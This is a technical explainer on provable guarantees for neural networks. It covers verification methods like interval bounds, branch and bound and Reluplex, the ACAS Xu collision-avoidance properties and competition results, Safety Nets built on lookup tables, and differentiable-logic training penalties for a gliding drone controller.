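# Provable guarantees for neural networks beyond local robustness, and what formal constraints cost

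## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Neural network verification is the study of mathematical proofs about what a neural network does. A test shows how a network behaves on one input, while a proof covers every input in a region, usually an infinite set, and so rules out failures that testing missed. For this reason, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) treats testing as insufficient for vehicle control, avionics and medical diagnosis. Proofs about programs are older than deep learning. Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer, as Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Turing went through the routine instruction by instruction, and proofs about neural networks still work in much the same way.

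Most of the research concerns local robustness, which means that small changes to a known input do not change the network's answer. Researchers can also prove other properties, such as compliance with rules for aircraft collision avoidance or the stability of a machine the network controls, but these guarantees usually require extra computing time or some loss of accuracy.

### Networks and specifications

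A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function σ, which together turn an input vector x into σ(Ax + b). The network therefore computes a function f from m real numbers to n real numbers. The most common activation function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network uses only this function, though some layers, typically the last, may have no activation. It is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and f is affine on each (every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant).

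Training sets the numbers in A and b, but we can rarely tell from them what the network computes. Bollig compares two networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The first has only 1, −1 and 0 as weights, and it computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, because max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It maps (3, 2) to 3.049 and (4, 9) to 9.026, so it seems to approximate the maximum, but a few sample values cannot establish how large its error is on other inputs.

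A specification is a precise statement of what a network must do. The usual form, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) set out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, is

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The precondition P selects the inputs that the specification covers, and the postcondition Q states the condition that their outputs must meet. A single counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, refutes the specification. In Albarghouthi's smallest example, the function is x + 1, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the specification is false.

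### Local robustness and its limits

Local robustness is one instance of this form. For an input x₀ that the network f puts in class c, and a radius ε, the specification is that for all x, if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then f puts x in class c. Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. If x₀ is a grayscale image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the precondition holds for every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.1.

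Local robustness became the standard property largely because image recognition has no obvious functional specification, meaning a formula that gives the right output for each input. Albarghouthi calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic here, since nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Bollig adds that anyone who could write such a definition would probably not need the network. Local robustness takes the answer at one input as given and requires only that it stay the same for nearby inputs, so it applies to any classifier and needs no subject-matter expert. It also addresses a defect that Szegedy and colleagues had already shown, which is that imperceptible changes to an image can flip the decision of even the most accurate networks.

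Verification tools then reinforced the focus on local robustness. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) points out that VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving specifications to verifiers, was developed around local robustness and could not express properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes much of this limitation.

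A proof of local robustness covers a small ball around one known input, but not the space between balls, where most new inputs lie. Cordeiro and colleagues see a reason to stay near the data, since it doesn't matter how a network behaves on inputs it will never receive, such as images of pure noise. But nobody has a mathematical definition of the inputs a vision system will receive, so small balls around the training examples serve as a rough substitute. Control problems are easier in this respect because their inputs are physical quantities with known limits, and a specification can cover all of them.

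Local robustness also doesn't cover properties that relate two varying inputs, because it compares each input x with one fixed input x₀. Global robustness, the subject of *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), requires that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ. Monotonicity requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. Bollig's version of fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity receive the same decision. Computer scientists call these properties hyperproperties, because no single run of the network can violate them.

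Local robustness also doesn't describe behaviour over time. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. Bollig gives the example of requiring that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below that threshold. This requirement covers the network and the machine it controls together, over many steps.

Finally, local robustness does not measure average accuracy. A classifier that gives every image the same label is locally robust at every input and radius, but it is correct only on images that have that label.

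### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns one of three results: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or inconclusive. It is sound if it never returns "proved" for a specification the network violates. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the specification. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "inconclusive" is sound.

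A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers work:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is f(x) ≥ −0.5, which is easy to check by hand. For x between −1 and 0, the second term is zero, so f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. For x between 0 and 1, both terms are active and f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The range of f is therefore [0, 1], and the property holds by a margin of 0.5. A network with thousands of neurons is too large to check this way, so a verifier needs a mechanical procedure.

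### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Albarghouthi gives the rules for computing these bounds. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses each input's lower bound where the weight is positive and its upper bound where the weight is negative, and the upper bound does the reverse. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new bounds.

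In the example, x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. The other neuron receives x in [−1, 1] and outputs a value in [0, 1]. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so the bound on f is [−1, 2]. This bound is sound because it contains the true range, but it doesn't show whether the property holds, because −1 is below −0.5.

The bound is loose because an output of −1 would require both ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which happens only at x = −1, and ReLU(x) = 1, which happens only at x = 1. Intervals record the range of each neuron but not the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, yet for x in [0, 1] the interval rules return [−1, 1]. But the method is fast and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

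### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a verification problem into smaller cases until the bounds settle each one. Cutting the example at x = 0 gives:

| Inputs | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x) | Interval bound on f | True range of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | only 1 |

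Both halves now have a lower bound of 0, which is above −0.5, and together they cover every input, so the property is proved. This holds even though the upper bound on the right half is still higher than the true maximum.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, gave the method its general form for neural networks. They first add the property to the network as extra layers, so that it becomes "the output is positive on the whole domain"; in the example, the new output would be f(x) + 0.5. The algorithm keeps a list of open cases, computes a lower bound on the output for each, and closes a case if its bound is positive. It also evaluates the network at particular points, and an output at or below zero is a counterexample that ends the search. For instance, x = −1 disproves the property f(x) ≥ 0.5, since f(−1) = 0.

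A verifier can split the range of an input or the behavior of a neuron. Splitting input ranges works well when there are few inputs but is impractical with thousands of pixels, so verifiers then split neurons into two cases: the ReLU is inactive and outputs zero, or it is active and passes its input through. The cut at 0 in the example does both, because ReLU(x) switches on at 0. The neuron ReLU(x + 1) is active on all of [−1, 1], so it needs no split. Avoiding splits matters because N neurons can have up to 2^N activation patterns, according to *Learning to Split* (2025), and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

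Splitting neurons also makes the method complete. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, f is affine on each remaining piece, and a linear program (a standard optimisation problem with an exact solution) can decide whether the property holds there. Interval bounds with input splitting are not complete. For example, the property f(x) ≤ 1 is true, but on a piece [a, b] of the right half, the interval upper bound is (b + 1) − a, which exceeds 1 by the width of the piece. The verifier therefore never finishes, however finely it splits the input. With both neurons fixed as active, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1, which proves the property there.

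Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Bunel and colleagues describe a relaxation from an earlier verifier, Planet, that bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of constants. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at least 0, at least x, and at most (x + 1)/2. Substituting these gives f(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0, and f(x) ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1. This is the exact range, found without splitting the interval, because the bounds depend on x. The best current verifiers combine such linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, according to the report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

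### How far to trust a proof

A verification method can be sound on paper while the software that implements it has bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In the 2026 main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems and had one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such results, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Vibecheck came second and had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI model.

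These counts may understate the errors. The true answer to most problems is unknown, so a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Two of the benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas whose answers the proposer knows in advance, and SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof with every "proved" verdict.

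A proof can also fail when the network runs, because most verifiers reason about real numbers, while networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Jia and Rinard, cited by Cordeiro and colleagues, found floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers had certified. A wide margin, like the distance between 0 and −0.5 in the example, absorbs ordinary rounding errors, but it does not protect against a malicious designer. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that an analysis cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

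### Three routes and four costs

One can get a guarantee by verifying a network after training, training it towards the property, or building the property into it. These methods differ in how much training time, running time (the time and memory the network needs for each answer) and proof time (including any human effort) they require, and in how much they reduce accuracy. Training time and running time are best stated as overhead, a multiple of what the same network needs without the guarantee.

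Verifying a trained network does not change it, so its accuracy and running time stay the same. The only extra time goes into the proof, which can fail because the property is false or the verifier runs out of time. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu, Ladner and colleagues report that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished; the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each. Image classifiers remain hard to verify. α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 local robustness problems in one set undecided after 1,000 seconds each, even though the developers had trained those classifiers for provable robustness.

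Training towards a property changes the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. In the example, one could add the penalty ReLU(−0.5 − f(x)) at sampled inputs. The penalty is zero wherever the property holds. This is a soft constraint, meaning that it discourages violations without excluding them. Differentiable logic produces such penalties automatically from a logical formula. A zero penalty at the samples doesn't prove that the property holds at other inputs, so a verifier still has to check the trained network.

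Certified training computes the loss from proven worst-case bounds instead of sampled outputs. In the example, the interval lower bound is −1, so the penalty is 0.5, although f satisfies the property everywhere. Training would therefore change an already correct network so that the property can be proved. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that networks do adapt in this way, until even crude interval bounds become tight. This adaptation takes training time and can reduce accuracy.

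One could build the property in by replacing f(x) with max(f(x), −0.5). This is a hard constraint, meaning that the output satisfies the property for every real x and any weights, and the proof is one line. Clipping a number takes almost no computation, but a constraint layer, which is a final layer that moves any output into the allowed set, may have to solve an optimisation problem for every input, which increases running time. The guarantee also covers only what the property states. If a badly trained f returned −3 where the right answer was 0.8, the clipped network would return −0.5, which satisfies the property but is wrong.

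The routes also differ in whether their guarantees survive retraining. A verifier's proof no longer applies once the network is retrained, so a new proof is needed. A hard constraint that holds for any weights still holds after retraining, but it adds computation every time the network produces an answer.

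## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving rules over whole regions of input

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard test case for proofs that cover a whole region of inputs. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is intended to replace TCAS, the system all large commercial aircraft must carry today. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, scored every possible advisory in every situation, and stored the scores in a lookup table.

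That table needs more than 2 GB of memory, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). It has already been reduced by a factor of about 180, but it still does not fit on current hardware. Recent flight management computers have 512 MB, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The prototype studied in *Reluplex* has 45 networks, which together take less than 3 MB.

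Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, which has nine, determine which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each and five outputs, one score for each advisory: clear of conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

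Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the system could still give a wrong advisory in an encounter that was not simulated. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties, each covering a region of inputs, and tried to prove them.

### Property 2 in full

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft. Katz and colleagues state three limits for this property: a minimum distance, a minimum speed for one's own aircraft and a maximum speed for the intruder. The other limits below are the ends of the input range, taken from property 7.

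| Input | Range in property 2 | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet (17.1 to 18.5 km) | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| Bearing of the intruder | −π to π radians | −π to π radians |
| Relative heading of the intruder | −π to π radians | −π to π radians |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second (349 to 366 m/s) | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 feet per second (0 to 18 m/s) | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

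If y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ are the other four scores, the postcondition is

y₁ < y₂ or y₁ < y₃ or y₁ < y₄ or y₁ < y₅.

This is a disjunction, so only one part has to be true. Scores of 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it because 4 is less than 5, even though "clear of conflict" is only the fourth-best advisory. A counterexample must make all four parts false, so y₁ must be at least as large as every other score. This is convenient for a verifier because it can search for an input that satisfies a single list of linear inequalities. Property 5 is less convenient because it requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, and a network can violate that in four ways, one for each advisory that might score lower.

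Unlike a ball around a data point, the region in property 2 includes every bearing and every heading, so the intruder can be ahead or behind and can fly in any direction. Even so, the region makes up only about 0.02% of the volume of the full input range. Local robustness would require the network to give the same advisory throughout the region as it gives at the centre. Property 2 has no such reference answer, so the advisory can vary across the region, and the property can expose an error at the centre itself.

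### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for these networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex assigns values to the variables and repeatedly corrects any that are out of range. It cannot handle ReLU, which isn't linear, so Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU. It allows these values to temporarily violate the ReLU function and corrects them later.

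Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that is their sum. The algorithm must determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0. The algorithm first raises the output to the minimum of 0.5, and raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU, so the algorithm raises the input, which equals x, to 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0. Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

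The algorithm found this solution without splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases. On larger problems, Reluplex splits a neuron only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Each split also tightens the bounds on other neurons, so on the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the rest was active or inactive.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Gurobi, the best of the other solvers, solved three.

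### What Reluplex proved

The table gives the results for the ten properties. Times are totals over all the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
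| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" not the best | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear of conflict" not the best | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" the best | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" the best | 1 proved | 50 hours |
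| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 undecided | no result |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, after "weak right" | "Strong left" the best | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" the best | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 problems in about ten days of computing. The difficulty depended heavily on the input region. Properties 3 and 4 restrict the distance to a 300-foot range and the bearing to within a few degrees, and their proofs took minutes per network. Reluplex did not finish Property 7, which covers the entire input range.

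The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They made no changes in response to the 35 counterexamples to property 2. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The developers considered this behaviour acceptable and the property too strict. A verifier cannot detect a mistake in the specification, because it only checks the network against it.

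The proofs have two other limits. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their checks on rounding error increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. The properties also concern single advisories, so they do not establish that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. That would require a proof about how both aircraft move over time, like the proofs for stable controllers.

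### Faster verifiers and larger networks

A verifier released a year later tracked how each neuron's bounds depend on the inputs and was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It also proved, within four hours, a property that Reluplex had not resolved after more than five days.

The annual verification competition still includes the ten properties. Tools now check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues left out, and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each problem has a limit of 116 seconds, so a tool has at most six hours for the whole set. The comparison with Reluplex's ten days is rough, because the hardware is also newer and most leading tools use graphics processors.

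Most of the speed comes from better bounds and less wasted work on splits. α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, gained a step in 2025 that removes the part of a case where the property already holds (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Its developers report that this more than halved the running time on one type of stability proof. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 46%, so nearly half of the problems no longer require an advanced verifier.

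Whether a verifier succeeds depends on the network's weights as well as on whether the property is true. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark called ReluSplitter, which rewrites networks from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. Each new network computes the same function, but more of its neurons can be either active or inactive in the input region, so the proof takes longer.

Several other benchmarks go beyond local robustness:

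| Benchmark | What the network must do | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Follow the ten properties above | 13,000 | 5 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Keep a simulated quadrotor drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| Cersyve | Provide a valid safety certificate for a controlled machine in every state | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft almost as a given linear model would | 203,000 | 4 |
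| Collins RUL | Predict an aircraft component's remaining life within an expected range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| ML4ACOPF | Predict power-grid settings that nearly satisfy the grid's physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| NN4Sys | Keep prediction errors bounded in databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 |
| cGAN | Generate an image of an obstacle at roughly the requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |

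Stability proofs cover large parts of the state space, but the networks are very small. The largest cGAN network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network but only five inputs, and the properties confine each to a small range. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears only in problems about small changes to images. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what verifiers can handle unless one also knows the size of the region and the number of inputs.

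Two sets of 50 problems introduced in 2026 reuse the ACAS Xu networks to test relational properties, including monotonicity. Both sets are available only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format.

### Training until the proof succeeds

A developer who finds a counterexample can add it to the training data and retrain the network, but new counterexamples may appear elsewhere in the region. Abstraction-refinement-guided training, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues proposed in *ART* (2020), makes the proof part of training. The method divides the region into boxes and computes bounds on the network's outputs over each box. It then adds a penalty for the distance between those bounds and the outputs that the property allows. If the bounds on a box are too loose, the method splits the box, much as branch and bound does. Once the penalty is zero on every box, the bounds prove that the property holds over the whole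 region.

Penalties at sampled inputs, such as those from differentiable logic, do not prove that a rule holds over a whole region. The method splits boxes during training, so the proof does not have to rely on one crude bound over the whole region. Lin and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu and reported that the guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly.

How much accuracy such training must lose depends on whether the property agrees with the data. If the lookup table satisfies the property, a network could in principle match the table perfectly and still provably satisfy the property. Property 2 may conflict with the table. If the 35 refuted networks learned their bias toward the previous advisory from the table, then a network that satisfies property 2 must depart from the table, and each departure counts as an error that longer training would not remove.

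### How much of a region is unsafe

A counterexample shows that a property fails somewhere, but not how often. A network that violates a rule at a few isolated points and one that violates it in half the region both fail verification. Probabilistic verification instead assumes a probability distribution over the inputs and proves bounds on the probability that the output is safe.

The function from the introduction, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), shows how this works. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the property is f(x) ≥ 0.5. Interval bounds prove the property for x between −0.5 and 1, which has probability 0.75. For x between −1 and −0.75, the output is at most 0.25, so this piece, which has probability 0.125, is entirely unsafe. The piece between −0.75 and −0.5 remains undecided. The probability of a safe output is therefore at least 0.75 and at most 1 −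 0.125 = 0.875. Splitting the undecided piece further brings the upper bound closer to the true probability, 0.75.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on the same procedure, applied to five inputs with Gaussian distributions. The probability of a box is easy to compute because it is the product of the probabilities of its sides, but large boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe are hard to find. To decide where to cut, the method runs the network on sampled inputs and concentrates on those whose outputs lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. It uses proven bounds to determine whether a box is safe, so an unlucky sample can make the result less precise but not wrong.

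They tested property 2 on nine of the ACAS Xu networks. For one network, they proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output was at least 98.5%. For another, it was between 92.3% and 97.2%, so at least 2.8% of the inputs, weighted by their probability, violate the property. Across the nine networks, the gap between the bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and the longest run took about six and a half minutes. Ordinary branch and bound, which halves the longest side of each box, did not finish within two hours on any of them.

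Li and colleagues describe the unsafe condition as "clear of conflict" having the lowest score, but in the original property the unsafe condition is "clear of conflict" having the highest score. The results fit the original better, because "clear of conflict" is the expected advice for a distant, slow intruder, and counting it as unsafe should make the safe probabilities low.

These percentages also depend on the assumed Gaussian distribution, so they are not shares of the region's volume. They would predict how often a real aircraft receives a bad score only if real encounters followed that distribution.

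### The lookup table as a complete specification

The ten properties describe only parts of what ACAS Xu should do, while the lookup table gives the right advisory for every situation on its grid. Safety Nets, which Christensen and colleagues studied at the German Aerospace Center, use this table as the specification. After training, a program runs the network on every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for a stored correction. If there is none, it uses the network's answer.

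The combined system therefore agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the network is. A worse network only needs more corrections, which take more memory. Overfitting helps here because the training data contain every case that the guarantee covers. The proof is a finite check and requires no verifier.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal and VCAS for vertical manoeuvres:

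| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The running time is negligible, since the system has to answer only once per second. The main overhead is memory, and for VCAS more than 99% of it stores corrections. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB. Networks trained to learn only which advisory is best needed far fewer corrections than networks trained to learn all the scores, especially when the networks were small.

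The guarantee holds only on the grid. The HCAS grid has 41 values for each angle, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. Inputs between grid points take the advisory of the nearest point. The original table-based systems instead interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points, so they may give a different advisory for those inputs.

An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues did cover the space between grid points. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, and verifiers, including Reluplex, checked whether the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table. Where a box had no proof, the system stored its table entries. Covering whole boxes gives a stronger guarantee, but the study covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. The networks agreed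 with the table on about 95% of the boxes and took up at least 122 MB.

### What the network adds

If a table already gives every right answer, the main reason to use a network is to save memory. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. But HCAS is much smaller than ACAS Xu, because it fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the five inputs. Its 40 tables have about 2.15 million grid points in total. A plain array with one byte per advisory would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. For VCAS the array would take 35 MiB, or about 17 MiB with two advisories in each byte, so even the proposed compact format would be no smaller. The array would also give exactly the same answers as the tables and need no training.

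The case for a network is stronger for the full ACAS Xu specification. Christensen and colleagues estimate that it would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each combination that now has its own network. At one byte per point, the table for a single combination would exceed the 512 MB of a current flight computer. If the networks still got 99.65% of the points right, only about 4.2 million corrections per combination would need to be stored. It is uncertain whether small networks could stay that accurate on a much more complicated table, and Christensen and colleagues expect a production system to be considerably larger than their own.

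## A glider drone: turning a written rule into a training penalty

The ACAS Xu developers trained their networks first and checked the rules afterwards. Differentiable logic brings the rules into training by translating a logical formula into a number that measures how badly the network violates it. Gradient descent then reduces that number along with the ordinary prediction error. This soft constraint can make a later proof more likely to succeed.

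*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a simulated gliding drone, partly because the ACAS Xu training data are not public. The drone comes from *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025). It is centimetres in size and imitates the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber, which glide long distances. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, and it should descend along the line y = −x, one metre down for every metre forward.

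The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Its six inputs are two velocities, the pitch angle, the rate at which that angle changes, and the two coordinates of the drone's position. Its one output, between 0.181 and 0.193, sets the centre of mass. Flinkow and colleagues wrote four rules for it:

| Rule | Situation | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Far above | At least 2 m above the line | At least 0.187, which pitches the drone down |
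| On course | Within 2 m of the line, at a suitable pitch angle | Between 0.184 and 0.19 |
| Diving | Up to 2 m above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast | At most 0.187, which pitches the drone up |
| Smoothness | Within 2 m of the line | Differs from the output at a recorded state by at most 0.3 times the distance to that state |

### From a formula to a number

DL2 (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known differentiable logic made for neural networks. It translates the comparison t ≤ t′ into max(t − t′, 0), which is zero if the comparison holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" becomes a sum and "or" becomes a product. DL2 has no separate operation for "not" and instead rewrites the formula, so that "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes t′ < t.

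The on-course rule requires 0.184 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 0.19, so its penalty is

max(0.184 − f(x), 0) + max(f(x) − 0.19, 0).

An output of 0.187 gives a penalty of 0 + 0 = 0. An output of 0.192 gives a penalty of 0 + 0.002 = 0.002. Since the penalty grows with the output, gradient descent lowers the output.

Property 2 of ACAS Xu, which requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than at least one other advisory, shows how "or" works. Scores of 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5 give 3 × 2 × 1 × 0 = 0. Scores of 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 violate the property and give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. (A strict comparison also adds a fixed penalty if the two sides are equal, which doesn't happen here.)

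Fischer and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the formula holds. This requires adding penalties for "and" and multiplying them for "or". The 2025 paper's table of logics swaps the two, apparently by mistake. If "and" were a product, the output of 0.192 would receive a penalty of 0 × 0.002 = 0, although it breaks the rule.

Fuzzy logics are much older and use degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true), which training tries to raise. In the version that Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, formalise, a violated comparison between positive numbers has the truth value 1 − (t − t′)/(t + t′). For the output of 0.192, the upper limit is therefore true to degree 1 − 0.002/0.382, or about 0.995. The logics differ in how they combine such values:

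| Logic | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 (0 is true) | a + b | a × b |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | a × b | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |

Some of these operations can stall training. If two conditions are both true to degree 0.2, the Łukasiewicz "and" is max(−0.6, 0) = 0, and a small change to either leaves it at 0. The gradient is zero, so training has no direction to follow, even though both conditions are mostly false.

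### Searching for the worst violation

A rule covers a whole region of inputs, so each training step starts by searching that region for an input with a high penalty. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point and computes how the penalty changes with the input. It then moves the input in the direction that raises the penalty and clips any coordinate that has left the region. After a fixed number of these moves, the training step changes the weights to reduce the penalty at the point the search found.

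The function from the introduction, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], shows how this can fail. Suppose the rule is f(x) ≥ 0.5, with the DL2 penalty max(0.5 − f(x), 0). A search that starts at x = −0.6 has a penalty of 0.1, which rises to the left, and two moves of 0.2 take it to the worst point, x = −1. A search that starts at x = −0.3 has f(x) = 0.7. The penalty is 0 there and just to either side, so the search does not move, although violations begin 0.2 to the left. Many random restarts make such misses less likely. Fischer and colleagues instead minimise the penalty for the negated rule. That penalty is positive at x = −0.3 and falls to the left, so the search moves towards the violations.

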